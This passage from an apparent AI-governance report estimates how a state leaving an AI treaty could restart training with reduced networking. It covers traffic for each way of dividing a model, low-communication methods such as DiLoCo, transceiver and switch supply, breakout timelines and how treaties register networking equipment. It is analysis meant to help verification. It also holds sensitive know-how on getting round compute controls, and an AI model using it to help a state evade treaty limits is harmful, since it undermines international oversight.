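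## Could a state train large models with less networking?

A state that could not get all 5,120 switches for the reference cluster could still train with much less networking. Public tests suggest that training would take roughly 5 to 50 per cent more computing time if the state linked a few large groups of accelerators with modest connections. However, those tests used far fewer accelerators than the reference cluster has, and mostly small models.

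The software would also run without the fast network. According to NVIDIA's *Attaching a Training Workload to the Cluster Fabric*, a job on several servers that cannot reach the fast network falls back to the ordinary network connection. The job still finishes, but far more slowly than the hardware allows, and NVLink works as usual inside each server. The size of the slowdown depends largely on how the developers divide the model.

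### What each way of dividing a model sends

Training a model takes much more memory than storing its parameters. Wojdyla (2026), in *Expert parallelism at hero scale*, counts 16 bytes per parameter for a common training method, which covers the parameters, their gradients and the optimiser's records. A trillion-parameter model would then need 16 terabytes, the memory of 200 H100s, not counting working space, so one eight-chip server could not train it in the usual way.

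Meta combined three methods to train Llama 3.1 405B, so that run gives a fair comparison of their traffic.

| Method | What accelerators exchange | Average sent per accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism, 8-way | Partial results, several times in every layer | about 38 GB/s |
| Data parallelism | Gradients, once per step | about 1 GB/s |
| Pipeline parallelism, 16 stages | Results at the boundary between stages | about 0.2 GB/s |

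(These are calculations for Meta's 128-accelerator copies and 6.2-second steps, using the standard form of each method.)

With tensor parallelism, accelerators must add up their partial results before any of them can start the next multiplication. At NVLink's speed, these exchanges take less than a tenth of a step. Through a 400 Gbit/s port, they would add about four seconds to each 6.2-second step, so developers keep tensor parallelism on the scale-up network.

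Expert parallelism is similarly demanding. In every layer with experts, accelerators may have to send tokens to one another and return the results. Engineers at Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, note that these transfers can take as long as the computation. They hide part of the delay by computing on one batch of tokens while transferring the next.

A model that a European consortium tested on JUPITER, a public supercomputer in Germany, shows the difficulty of training with less networking. The model has 952 billion parameters and sends each token to 8 of 384 experts, according to *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026). At the speed the consortium reached, sending every token to experts on other servers would take nearly 40 gigabytes per second per GPU, calculated at two bytes per number. JUPITER's network provides 25. Engineers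 therefore have to keep most of this traffic inside the server or move the experts' parameters to the tokens. *HybridEP* (2025) combines moving tokens with moving parameters to extend expert parallelism across data centres.

Pipeline parallelism sends much less, because data crosses the network only where one group of layers ends and the next begins. For Llama 3.1 405B, about 33 kilobytes per token cross each boundary, and a gradient of the same size returns later. One copy of the model processed about 131,000 tokens per step, so it sent 4.3 gigabytes forward across each boundary. By comparison, the gradients for that copy's weights came to 810 gigabytes.

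*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a method called SWARM that trained billion-parameter models as a pipeline over links of only 500 Mbit/s, with good use of the GPUs. But every token has to cross every boundary between pipeline stages, so the traffic grows with the amount of text. If Meta had split its whole cluster between two halls, with the first half of the model's layers in one and the second half in the other, about 520 gigabytes would have crossed between them in each direction at every step, not far below the 810 gigabytes that data parallelism would have needed.

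In data parallelism, network traffic depends on the number of parameters and on how often the copies of the model synchronise, but not on how much text they process. A developer can therefore give each copy more text between exchanges without adding traffic.

### Synchronising a trillion-parameter model

Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and each gradient takes two bytes. Each copy sends 2 terabytes of gradients and receives 2 terabytes of averages, so it moves 4 terabytes in total.

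If the copy is spread over 1,024 accelerators with 400 Gbit/s ports, the accelerators can together move about 51 terabytes per second, and synchronising takes 0.08 seconds. Synchronising through one shared 100 Gbit/s link takes 320 seconds. If the copies synchronise only every 100 steps, that delay averages 3.2 seconds per step.

Whether 3.2 seconds matters depends on how long a step takes. The arithmetic for each step takes about 15 seconds if each copy processes a million tokens, every token uses all the parameters, and the accelerators are H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed.

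| Connection and timing | Synchronising, per step | Increase in training time |
|---|---|---|
| 400 Gbit/s per accelerator, every step | 0.08 s | under 1% |
| One 100 Gbit/s link, every step | 320 s | about 22-fold |
| One 100 Gbit/s link, every 100 steps | 3.2 s | about 22% |
| The same, with 4-bit updates | 0.8 s | about 5% |

The example leaves out two things that would help the state. Most links can send and receive at once, which would halve the transfer times, and copies can keep computing during a transfer. It also leaves out delays, faults and congestion on links shared by many copies, which would slow transfers. Most importantly, it assumes that a fast network already connects the 1,024 accelerators in each copy, and that synchronising rarely does not make the model worse.

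These estimates assume that every token uses all the parameters, but many recent large models use only a fraction of them for each token. The JUPITER model, for example, uses 32.8 billion of its 952 billion. At the same computing speed, the arithmetic for a million tokens would take half a second, but the copies would still have to synchronise nearly all the parameters. The 3.2 seconds of waiting would then make training take more than seven times as long. With ten links instead of one and 4-bit updates, training would take about 16 per cent longer. Ten 100 Gbit/s links for 1,024 accelerators is still tiny compared with the original network, so training a sparse model would be harder for the state but might still be feasible.

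### Training with rare synchronisation

In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers introduced DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, a method for training copies of a model that rarely synchronise. Each group of accelerators starts from the same parameters, θ, and trains its own copy for H steps on its own share of the text. If there are M groups and group m ends up with parameters θₘ, the groups calculate the average difference:

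Δ = (1/M) Σ (θ − θₘ)

They use Δ in place of a gradient to update θ. This "outer" update has momentum, so it continues partly in the direction of earlier updates. All the groups then start again from the new θ.

Averaging the changes accumulated over many steps is cruder than averaging every gradient. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) identifies this loss of quality as the tradeoff for the method's reduced communication.

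The original DiLoCo experiments used eight groups and small models. The MIRI catalogue reports that a 150-million-parameter model did about as well as with ordinary training when the groups synchronised every 500 steps. Prime Intellect, a company that trains models on computers in different countries, then used the method to train a 1.1-billion-parameter model. It fell slightly behind ordinary training when the groups synchronised every 125 steps, and further behind when they synchronised every 500.

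*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) makes the most careful comparison. The team trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters both ways, tuned the settings for each, and used the results to choose settings for models of 4 and 10 billion parameters. The groups synchronised every 30 steps. The team compared the models by their loss, which is their average error in predicting text.

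With two groups, the 10-billion-parameter model had a loss 0.19 per cent lower than with ordinary training. With four groups, its loss was 0.29 per cent higher. With eight groups, the loss was 3.9 per cent higher than with ordinary training for the smallest model, but only 1.1 per cent higher at 2.4 billion parameters, the largest size tested with eight groups.

These differences look trivial, but loss falls slowly as computing grows. By the authors' own formula for ordinary training, making up 0.29 per cent takes about 6 per cent more computing, and 1.1 per cent takes about 25 per cent more. (This conversion assumes that the amount of text grows in proportion to the model, as it did in their experiments.)

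Charles and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo improves relative to ordinary training as models grow. Their results for four groups do not fully support this. DiLoCo's penalty relative to ordinary training was 0.26 per cent at 2.4 billion parameters and 0.29 per cent at 10 billion, while their fitted formulas predict that four groups should have beaten ordinary training by that size. The researchers did not retune the settings for the largest models, which may explain the difference. Even so, these results do not justify assuming that the penalty disappears at a trillion parameters.

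In simulations of training Llama 3.1 405B, keeping accelerators computing 95 per cent of the time required 324 Gbit/s between groups of accelerators with ordinary data parallelism, and 34 Gbit/s using DiLoCo with 100 steps between exchanges. For DeepSeek-V3, a sparse model with 671 billion parameters, the figures were 687 and 72 Gbit/s.

In the original method, every group sends everything at once and then waits. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) had the groups exchange a few layers at a time, continue training during the transfer, and compress each number to four bits. In a simulation of models with 1 to 100 billion parameters, this kept accelerators busy 95 per cent of the time with 1 to 5 Gbit/s between sites, whereas ordinary data parallelism needed 100 to 300 Gbit/s. They report similar quality in their real training runs,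 which had two groups and at most 4 billion parameters.

Sending a few layers at a time also saves accelerator memory, which would help a state with older chips. DiLoCo normally needs 66 per cent more memory for the model's state than ordinary training, because each group also keeps the shared parameters and their momentum. Douillard and colleagues calculate that the streaming version can hold most of this extra data in the host computer's memory, so the accelerators need only 2 per cent more than in ordinary training.

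Other researchers are still trying to reduce the waiting time. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) lets groups synchronize only approximately at each exchange. Its results are comparable to DiLoCo's, but there is a trade-off between keeping accelerators busy and keeping training stable.

### The largest runs

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens using DiLoCo over the internet, with up to 14 servers, or 112 H100s. The model scored 32.7 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while Meta's older Llama 2 7B scored 41.7. Llama 2 was trained on twice as much text, so the gap does not isolate the effect of the slow links.

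Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report a much stronger result in *Covenant-72B*. They trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections, and describe the run as the largest of its kind up to March 2026. Each participant needed at least one server with eight Nvidia B200s. Participants synchronised every 30 steps and sent only 1 value in 64, reduced to two bits plus a label for its position. By these figures, each upload was about 2 gigabytes, which takes 16 seconds on a 1 Gbit/s connection.

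Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, compared with 65.6 for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained on nearly twice as much text in a conventional cluster. Covenant-72B did worse on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, scoring 80.6 against 84.3. The comparison is not controlled, because the models were trained on different text, and Llama 2 dates from 2023. But Covenant-72B's training run used about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, nearly half the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. A government therefore cannot rule out that accelerators without a scale-out network could approach that limit.

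However, Covenant-72B was trained on very few accelerators at a time. Its batch size and number of steps imply that at most about 25 participants contributed to an average step, or about 200 GPUs if each participant had one eight-GPU server. Every participant downloads the others' updates, so in a run with 8,192 servers, each server would have to download about 16 terabytes per exchange. A run of that size would need another way to combine the updates.

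Google has tested more closely controlled versions. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026), eight groups sent updates to a central program that did not wait for slow or broken groups. The method needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth of data parallelism. It matched the quality of ordinary training for models with up to 9 billion parameters, and for sparse models that use up to 3.8 billion at a time. After a trillion tokens of training, a 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8 per cent on text tests, compared with 70.1 per cent for ordinary training.

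The same team trained one model on two types of Google TPU that ran at different speeds. Mixing them caused little or no loss of quality on text tests, and the faster chips did not have to wait for the slower ones. This would help a state that had to combine different generations of stored chips. However, the team's figures for clusters of up to 2.4 million chips come from simulated failures, and its real experiments used about a thousand chips.

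| Work | Largest model | Groups | Traffic compared with synchronising every step | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo, 2023 | 0.15 billion (in the test cited here) | 8 | 500 times less | About equal |
| Charles and colleagues | 10 billion | 4 | Over 100 times less | Loss 0.29% higher |
| Decoupled DiLoCo Team | 9 billion | 8 | About 100 times less | About equal |
| Lidin and colleagues | 72 billion | At most about 25 on average | About 4,400 times less | Near Llama 2 70B, with no controlled comparison |

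(The last two figures for Covenant-72B are calculations. The traffic figure multiplies the 30-step interval by the compression ratio of 146.)

### How many switches this saves

Infrequent synchronisation lets a state combine data centres that are far apart, but it saves few switches because each group of chips still needs its own internal network.

| Groups in the reference cluster | Accelerators per group | 64-port switches inside the groups | Transceiver ends per accelerator |
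|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65,536 | 5,120 | 6 |
| 8 | 8,192 | 5,120 | 6 |
| 32 | 2,048 | 3,072 | 4 |
| 1,024 | 64 | 1,024 | 2 |
| 8,192 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

(These are calculations that assume full bandwidth inside each group and optical server links, and they leave out the few slow links between groups.)

Dividing the cluster into eight groups saves nothing with these switches, because each group of 8,192 accelerators still needs three tiers. With 128-port switches, each group would need only two tiers, and the total would fall from 2,560 switches to 1,536. Large savings require hundreds or thousands of groups, far more than anyone tested in the work above.

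Using that many groups causes two problems. Each group must hold a full copy of the model, so by Wojdyla's rule eight H100s could train a model of at most 40 billion parameters in the usual way. An NVL72 rack could hold nearly 900 billion if its GPUs have as much memory as a B200. The groups must also split the batch, the text the model processes in each step. Llama 3.1 405B used about 16 million tokens per step. If 8,192 groups split that equally, each would get about 2,000 tokens, too few for the accelerators to run efficiently. Larger batches would keep them busy, and Charles and colleagues find that DiLoCo tolerates larger batches than ordinary training does. As batches grow, though, each extra token eventually improves the model less.

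### Thinner networks within one site

A state could also keep synchronising at every step but use a network with less bandwidth inside the data centre. Meta did this on a large scale for Llama 3, but its next network was less oversubscribed, so its engineers presumably found the lower bandwidth a handicap.

JUPITER is useful evidence because it was not built mainly for AI. Each GPU has a 200 Gbit/s InfiniBand connection, half the speed of the ports in the reference cluster. The consortium's first attempts processed 90 tokens per second per GPU. Its engineers then removed most of the optimiser's communication, moved some data to the host processors' memory and freed memory on the GPUs. Throughput rose 14-fold, to about 1,300 tokens per second per GPU, on the same network.

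At that speed, the GPUs do about 26 per cent of the arithmetic of which an H100 is capable. Wojdyla reports 21.5 per cent for a 535-billion-parameter sparse model on an NVL72 cluster, with its much faster scale-up network. The two figures are for different models and chips, so they do not show that the network made no difference. They do show that good engineers can get ordinary efficiency from a fairly slow network. At 1,300 tokens per second each, JUPITER's 384 GPUs would reach 10^24 operations in about four months. (Both the 26 per cent and the four months are calculations.)

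"Rail-only" networks take the idea further by leaving out connections that training rarely uses. Each rail is a separate network linking the accelerators in the same position in every server or rack. This works much like DeepSeek's multi-plane network, which caused no measurable slowdown with 2,048 GPUs.

With NVL72 racks, the reference cluster would have 72 rails of 911 accelerators each. Two tiers of switches are enough for a rail of that size, so the cluster would need about 3,200 switches with 64 ports each instead of 5,120, and four transceiver ends per accelerator instead of six. Expert parallelism is the main risk because it may send tokens from any accelerator to any other. If the experts do not all fit inside one rack, NVLink has to carry the extra traffic between rails.

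### Why reinforcement learning needs less

Developers first train a model to predict text (pre-training). They increasingly follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model to make successful kinds of attempts more likely. Much of the computing goes into generating the attempts, which is ordinary use of a model. Each copy of the model can do this without exchanging data with the others.

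The accelerators that generate attempts need updated parameters from time to time and send text back. For a trillion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter, an update is 2 terabytes and takes 160 seconds to send over a 100 Gbit/s link. A billion tokens of finished attempts take up only about 2 gigabytes at the MIRI catalogue's cautious figure of 17 bits per token. The generators can keep working with slightly old parameters while an update arrives, although attempts from a model that is too far out of date are less useful for training the current one.

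If, for illustration, 80 per cent of the reference cluster generated attempts and 20 per cent trained, only about 13,100 accelerators would need a fast network, which would take 1,024 switches instead of 5,120. The accelerators generating attempts would still need enough connected memory to hold the model. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model fits easily in an NVL72 rack but not in a server with eight H100s.

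Prime Intellect showed in 2025 that reinforcement learning can work over the internet. For INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, contributors in many places generated the model's attempts and a central group of accelerators did the training. There is less evidence from the largest clusters. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's newest cluster was doing useful work more than 90 per cent of the time during reinforcement learning and more than 85 per cent during pre-training. Those figures mainly reflect time lost to interruptions, and the cluster has up to 800 Gbit/s of network bandwidth per GPU, so they don't measure how well reinforcement learning would run on a poor network.

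A state would still need a good pre-trained model to start from. If it had kept one from before the treaty, or could download one, it might improve that model with reinforcement learning long before it had the networking equipment to pre-train a successor.

### How much efficiency a state would lose

When pre-training is split between two and eight large groups, making up for the measured loss of quality takes between zero and about 25 per cent more computing. Waiting for a 100 Gbit/s link adds 5 to 22 per cent in the trillion-parameter example, if every token uses all the parameters. Together these give the range of 5 to 50 per cent. A badly prepared state could do much worse at first, as the rate of 90 tokens per second on JUPITER suggests.

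Links can also be too slow for any of this to work. The MIRI catalogue calculates that 128 groups of 128 H100s, connected as a pipeline by links of 1 Mbit/s, would process 12.5 tokens per second, while Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B at 2.6 million tokens per second. Even if compression made the pipeline 100 times faster, it would still be about 2,000 times slower than Meta's run.

Between that extreme and a normal cluster, evidence quickly becomes scarce as training runs get larger. The controlled comparisons go up to about 10 billion parameters and eight groups, and Google's latest experiments used about a thousand real chips. Using all 65,536 accelerators this way would involve about 65 times as many, and a state might discover only during the run that the method no longer worked well.

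## How much would missing networking equipment lengthen breakout?

A state with working accelerators, power and cooling but no scale-out network could probably restart a cluster of the reference size in six weeks to a year. The shortest estimate assumes the government takes equipment from its own data centres, and the longest assumes manufacturers make every part from scratch. If power or chips took longer to restore, the missing network might add no delay. No state has tried this, so these estimates come from a simple model and companies' experience of building large clusters quickly.

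### Three limits

Suppose a state starts to rebuild at time zero. After t months, the number of accelerators it can use together is the smallest of three numbers:

A(t) = min [ W(t), P(t), (S + r·t)/m ]

W(t) is the number of accelerators in working order, and P(t) is the number the state can power and cool. The last term is the number it can connect, where S is its starting stock of transceivers, r is the number of transceivers it receives each month, and m is the number each accelerator needs.

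The model counts transceivers because they are the scarcest part of the network. The examples below use m = 4, which fits the reference cluster if it has copper server links and a separate module at each end of every optical link. With optical server links and modules that each serve two links, m would be 3.

The rate r covers only what the state receives, which could be far less than the world produces. Under a complete embargo, r might be close to zero for a country without its own factories. The state would then have to rely on S, and a hidden or requisitioned stock of 262,144 transceivers would be enough for one reference cluster.

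### One cluster and five million accelerators

The reference cluster is a small case. A state with five million accelerators in storage, about a quarter of the world total that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, would need 20 million transceivers. LEDinside's *AI Data Centers Ignite a Laser Shortage Wave* (2025) reports a TrendForce forecast for 2026 that works out to about 5.25 million fast transceivers a month.

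| What the state receives | Transceivers per month | Reference cluster | Five million accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the world's 2026 output | 5.25 million | 1.5 days | 3.8 months |
| Half of it (China's factories only) | 2.6 million | 3 days | 7.6 months |
| A tenth (world output cut by 90%) | 525,000 | 15 days | 3.2 years |
| A twentieth (American factories only) | 262,500 | 1 month | 6.3 years |

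(These are calculations. They assume no initial stock and a constant rate, and leave out the wait for the first delivery and the time for installation.)

The shares for China and the United States are assumptions. Chinese companies lead in assembly, but they could keep making half of the world's output only until they ran out of foreign lasers and signal processors, unless they found substitutes. The American share is little more than a guess, and it may rise. TrendForce lists Coherent, Lumentum and Applied Optoelectronics among the companies that have begun to expand.

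Actual output in 2026 may be higher than the table assumes. Lightwave's *Cignal AI says hyperscaler investment is “radically” reshaping the optical components market* reports that makers shipped nearly 20 million modules of 400 Gbit/s or faster in the first quarter. At that rate, world output would cover the large stockpile in three months. Cignal AI (2026) also expects makers to ship over 10 million 1.6 Tbit/s modules this year, each with the capacity of four of the reference cluster's ports.

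For the large stockpile, switches could take longer to obtain than transceivers. Five million accelerators arranged as 76 copies of the reference cluster would need about 390,000 switches with 64 ports each. By the earlier estimate from IDC's sales figures, buyers spend enough on fast switches to pay for about 73,000 of these per quarter, so the order would take 16 months of world sales. The leaner four-plane design would take about five months. Both durations are rough because they convert revenue into switches at a single price.

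### Starting with part of the stockpile

The times needed to connect all five million accelerators overstate the delay, because the state could start training long before it had connected them all. If world output of networking equipment fell by 90 per cent and the state received everything that remained, it could still connect about 131,000 accelerators a month, enough for two reference clusters, and 1.6 million in a year. Other governments would worry most about the first dangerous training run, which might need only a small part of the stockpile.

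How long that run would take depends on when the state stops waiting for parts. Say that the run needs C operations, that deliveries connect ρ accelerators a month (ρ = r/m), and that each accelerator performs c operations a month. If the state waits w months and then trains on everything it has connected, training takes C/(cρw) months. A longer wait gives it a bigger cluster and a shorter run. The total, w + C/(cρw), is smallest when the state spends as long waiting as training, and it then comes to:

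T = 2√(C/(cρ))

Cutting deliveries by 90 per cent multiplies the time to connect the whole stockpile by ten, but it multiplies the time to finish a given run by only about three, because that time is inversely proportional to the square root of the delivery rate. One example is a run of 10^27 operations, a thousand times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, on H100s running at the speed they assume.

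| Share of 2026 output | Best size of cluster | Waiting plus training |
|---|---|---|
| All | 710,000 accelerators | 1.1 months |
| A tenth | 225,000 | 3.4 months |
| A twentieth | 159,000 | 4.8 months |

(These are calculations without installation time. They assume that the software works equally well at every size.)

A state that could add accelerators during the run would finish about 30 per cent sooner still. At a tenth of 2026 output, a run of only 10^24 operations would take about three days. For runs that small, installation would take much longer than waiting for parts.

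Companies already open their data centres in stages. Epoch AI forecast that the first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater site would be running in March 2026, 18 months before the whole site.

### Installation and testing

xAI's Colossus is the best-known example of fast installation. NVIDIA (2024) announced that the two companies had built the facility and its 100,000-GPU machine in 122 days, and that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. Like the reference cluster, Colossus has a three-tier network.

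The Colossus build is close to a best case, however. Data Center Frontier's *The Colossus Supercomputer* notes that xAI used a former Electrolux factory, so it did not have to construct a building. NVIDIA sold much of the equipment and helped install it, but a state that had just left a treaty might not get such help. It is also unclear whether xAI deployed all the GPUs in the 19 days. Data Center Frontier interprets the figure that way, but NVIDIA's announcement gives only the date when training began, and xAI could have started with some of the racks.

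Epoch AI assumes a slower pace in its database of large American data centres. It allows 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, or longer if power or cooling is late. That time covers fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. A sealed hall would already have its interior and racks, so one to four months seems a reasonable range for putting a network back into a hall of the reference size.

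Part of that time would go on testing, because failures are frequent with so many parts, even if each one is reliable. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that a training job on a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first failure less than half an hour after it starts if the links to the switches each last five years on average. By the same arithmetic, the reference cluster would have its first failed link after about 40 minutes. Engineers have to find the least reliable links before a long run and set up the software to survive the remaining failures.

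Smaller clusters need this work too. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on a family of open language models, describes an initial testing period on both clusters the developers used, which revealed badly seated cables and communication software that listed the servers in the wrong order. The developers call the hardware vendors' help "indispensable". A state under sanctions might have to manage without that help, and if it had requisitioned its parts, it might also have to combine different brands. Using many suppliers is difficult even for cloud companies. IEEE ComSoc reports that the shortage has pushed them from two or three suppliers of optical parts to between five and seven, and that approving and managing so many is a new challenge.

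The state could start training on an imperfect network while technicians replaced the faulty parts. Khashab and colleagues describe how operators switch off faulty links so that those links do not slow the rest of the cluster, though this leaves some routes with much less bandwidth than others, especially early in a cluster's life.

For the five-million stockpile, installation could become the limit. Even if xAI's team did install 100,000 GPUs in 19 days, one team working at that pace would take 2.6 years to install the whole stockpile. The state would need eight such teams working at once to keep up with deliveries at full 2026 output, but only one at a tenth of that output.

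### Four starting points

How much the missing network matters depends on what else the treaty removed. The table compares four cases for a state that wants to run the reference cluster.

| What the treaty left | What the state has to restore | Rough time to restart |
|---|---|---|
| A complete data hall under seal | Nothing, apart from testing and repairs | Days to a month |
| Chips, power and cooling, but no scale-out network | Switches, transceivers and perhaps network cards | 6 weeks to a year |
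| Chips only, with power and cooling dismantled | A usable site and the network | 4 months to 2 years or more |
| No chips | Chips, and perhaps the factories that make them | 1 to 5 years with factories; perhaps a decade or more without |

(The first three ranges are estimates built from the times in this section and the production times given earlier. The last row reports published estimates, which are not specific to a cluster of this size.)

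If the hall were complete, the state would only have to restore power and cooling, check the equipment and replace what had failed. Other governments would then have at most a few weeks to respond.

Removing the network adds between one and about eleven months to breakout. Requisition is the fastest route. If collecting and sorting the parts took two to four weeks and installation took one to four months, the state would be training within six weeks to five months. With new equipment made from finished wafers, it would take roughly three to seven months. If the chips inside the switches and transceivers also had to be made, it would take six to twelve months. These times assume that the state gets priority at a working factory. At the back of a queue like that of 2026, the state could wait years.

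A state could also skip some of this by training on a thinner network, with the loss of efficiency described earlier. It would probably start training on the chips it could connect in the first weeks and expand the network as parts arrived.

### When power takes longer

If the treaty had also dismantled power and cooling, the missing network would add to the delay only if it took longer to restore than they did.

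Pilz and colleagues put Colossus at 300 megawatts in March 2025, which is 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling. At that rate, the reference cluster would need about 98 megawatts. An ordinary American customer could wait years for such a connection. Lovely (2026), in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*, cites a national average of four years, and puts the building shell alone at 18 to 24 months in most markets. If a state had to wait that long, it could order its switches years into the wait without delaying the cluster.

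But a government breaking a treaty would be very unlikely to wait in the ordinary queue for power. It could put the accelerators beside an existing power station, divert electricity from a steelworks or install gas turbines, as xAI has done for its second Colossus. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far at about four months. If the government matched that but had to have its networking equipment made from scratch, the missing equipment would add several months. If it requisitioned the equipment, or needed a year to get power, there would be little or no added delay.

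Power is a much bigger obstacle to using the whole stockpile. Five million accelerators at 1.5 kilowatts each need 7.5 gigawatts. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) gives a count of about 230,000 accelerators for 300 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each, which would lower the total to 6.5 gigawatts. Quartz (2026) reports that only five data centres of a gigawatt or more were due to come online in 2026, and that the fastest, Colossus 2, was aiming to reach a gigawatt in 12 months. The state would need to build seven or eight one-gigawatt sites at once. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites usually go from empty land to operation in under two years.

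The main constraint can shift from power to transceivers over time. If all the new sites open after 12 months and the state receives a tenth of 2026 transceiver output, it has no power for the first 12 months and stores the transceivers as they arrive. When the sites open, it can connect 1.6 million accelerators, and the shortage of transceivers delays the rest over the next two years. If it received all of that output instead, it would have every transceiver it needed eight months before the sites opened.

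### When chips need repair

Some accelerators will not work after years in storage. There is little evidence on how many, but experience with new hardware suggests a state would need to test them all. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of about 2,000 accelerators of a type that had recently entered service. Its operators screened the servers and set aside faulty ones before each job, and large jobs then ran much longer without failing. Repairs still depended mainly on when an outside company could service the accelerators. A state cut off from the manufacturer might not get faulty accelerators repaired at all.

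A few failures can put many chips out of use. If 2 per cent of the accelerators were dead, spread at random, and each one disabled its eight-chip server, 15 per cent of the total would be unavailable until technicians had regrouped the good ones. That loss would matter to a state with only 65,536 accelerators. But a state with five million could discard every faulty server and still have far more accelerators than it could connect in the first year, so chip repair would delay it only if storage had ruined most of the stockpile.

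### Why estimates for destroyed chips differ

If the treaty had destroyed the chips, a country would almost certainly have the network ready before it had replacement chips. Scher and colleagues write that if existing chips and the chip supply chain were decommissioned, a country might need "a decade or more" to build the necessary infrastructure. They give this as an argument against their own proposal, which keeps chips intact under monitoring.

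A 2026 simulation of military strikes on American and Chinese computing capacity produced much shorter delays, of roughly one to five years. Destroying between half and nine-tenths of a country's existing chips made little difference by itself, because production was growing so fast that new chips soon replaced them. Strikes on chip factories were far more effective, as was continuing to destroy new data centres as they opened. But the government could recover much of the lost time by giving most of its surviving chips to one leading company.

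The two estimates start from different situations. In the simulation, at least a tenth of the chips and many of the companies that supply chip factories survive the strikes, and the government spends whatever it takes to keep to its original schedule. Better software also reduces the number of chips it needs. Scher and colleagues assume the treaty has removed the chips and closed the supply chain, so a state would have to rebuild the factories, and probably the machines inside them, before it could make its first accelerator. The simulation also measures the delay in reaching a given level of AI, while Scher and colleagues' decade is the time needed to build the infrastructure.

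Neither estimate quite fits a treaty that destroyed stored chips but let factories continue making chips for phones and cars. The simulation's estimate is closer, because much of the supply chain would still exist. A decade's delay would require closing at least the most advanced part of an industry that the rest of the economy uses. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI, treats the dismantling of data centres, chips and chip production as an open question. It also warns that breakout could be very short, even with little computing power, if a state already had AI systems that could automate AI research. In that case, no delay in restoring hardware would help much.

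### How much delay would be useful

A six-month delay helps a lot if other governments can respond in five months, but little if they need two years. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models this for two countries that have agreed to pause, one with more advanced AI. If the country behind cheats, the leader loses its lead unless it can detect the breach and respond before the other catches up. In the model, catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two, because computing capacity keeps growing while both countries comply. A response that takes a year might be just fast enough at first, but would come too late after a year of compliance.

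Removing the networking equipment from stored chips could make up for some of that. If the trailing country needed the stored chips to catch up and took six months longer to connect them, its catch-up time after two years would return to about 12 months. If it requisitioned equipment, the delay might be only six weeks, which would not make up for even the time lost in the first year.

The same delay would slow a member that left the treaty for a legitimate reason. Finke imagines a country outside the treaty that acquires enough chips for a large training run and starts building a data centre. Based on the fastest construction so far, Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, so that members could leave in time to stay ahead of that country. A member whose chips had no network might need up to a year to restart them. It could shorten this by ordering switches and transceivers on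 the day it gave notice, but if the treaty allowed that, a member planning to break out could do the same.

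## Can a treaty count networking equipment?

If a member ordered switches before leaving a treaty, the others could object only if they noticed the order. A register of networking equipment might help them notice. Inspectors could probably keep one for NVLink switch trays and large switches, which are fairly few and come from a handful of designers. But they could not count transceivers accurately enough to detect that one reference cluster's worth was missing.

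### What the existing proposals cover

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues defines "AI hardware" as all computer hardware for training and running AI, including networking equipment, power supplies and cooling equipment. But the duties that follow mostly concern "AI chips", a narrower term. Members would have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, for example, but that clause does not cover switches.

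The register of chip clusters goes a little further. Within 120 days, each member would list the location, type, quantity and available serial numbers of the AI chips in every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, along with their "associated interconnects". It would then update the list at least every 90 days. For the interconnects, a member might only need to write "InfiniBand, 400 Gbit/s" beside each group of chips, or it might have to list every switch and cable. Either way, the register would leave out warehoused switches that connect to no chips, which is the equipment a state preparing to break out would want.

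The draft also uses bandwidth to decide which chips form a cluster. Chips count as networked if they are in the same place, if they work together on a job, or if the links between their separate servers add up to more than 25 Gbit/s. Scher and colleagues chose this threshold because internet connections outside data centres are slower, so the rule would spare ordinary people. A single port in the reference cluster runs at 16 times the threshold. Under the same-place rule, a warehouse of sealed accelerators would count as a networked cluster even with no cables between them. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the same 25 Gbit/s threshold and describes many of its numbers as guesses.

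Scher and colleagues propose monitoring factories that produce AI chips "and relevant hardware", a term they leave to an annex to define. The production steps they list are those for accelerators. Switch chips fall under a broader rule on "advanced" chips, meaning any made on a 28-nanometre or finer process. Members would need authorisation to sell these chips to outside countries but could trade them freely among themselves, so inspectors would learn little about a member's own purchases.

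Other proposals treat the network mainly as a place to measure or limit traffic. Baker and colleagues suggest network taps, devices that intercept data passing between chips so that inspectors can check it against the declared work. They treat finding hidden data centres as a separate task, for which their options include whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) mentions that a treaty might set a "networking limit" for data centres.

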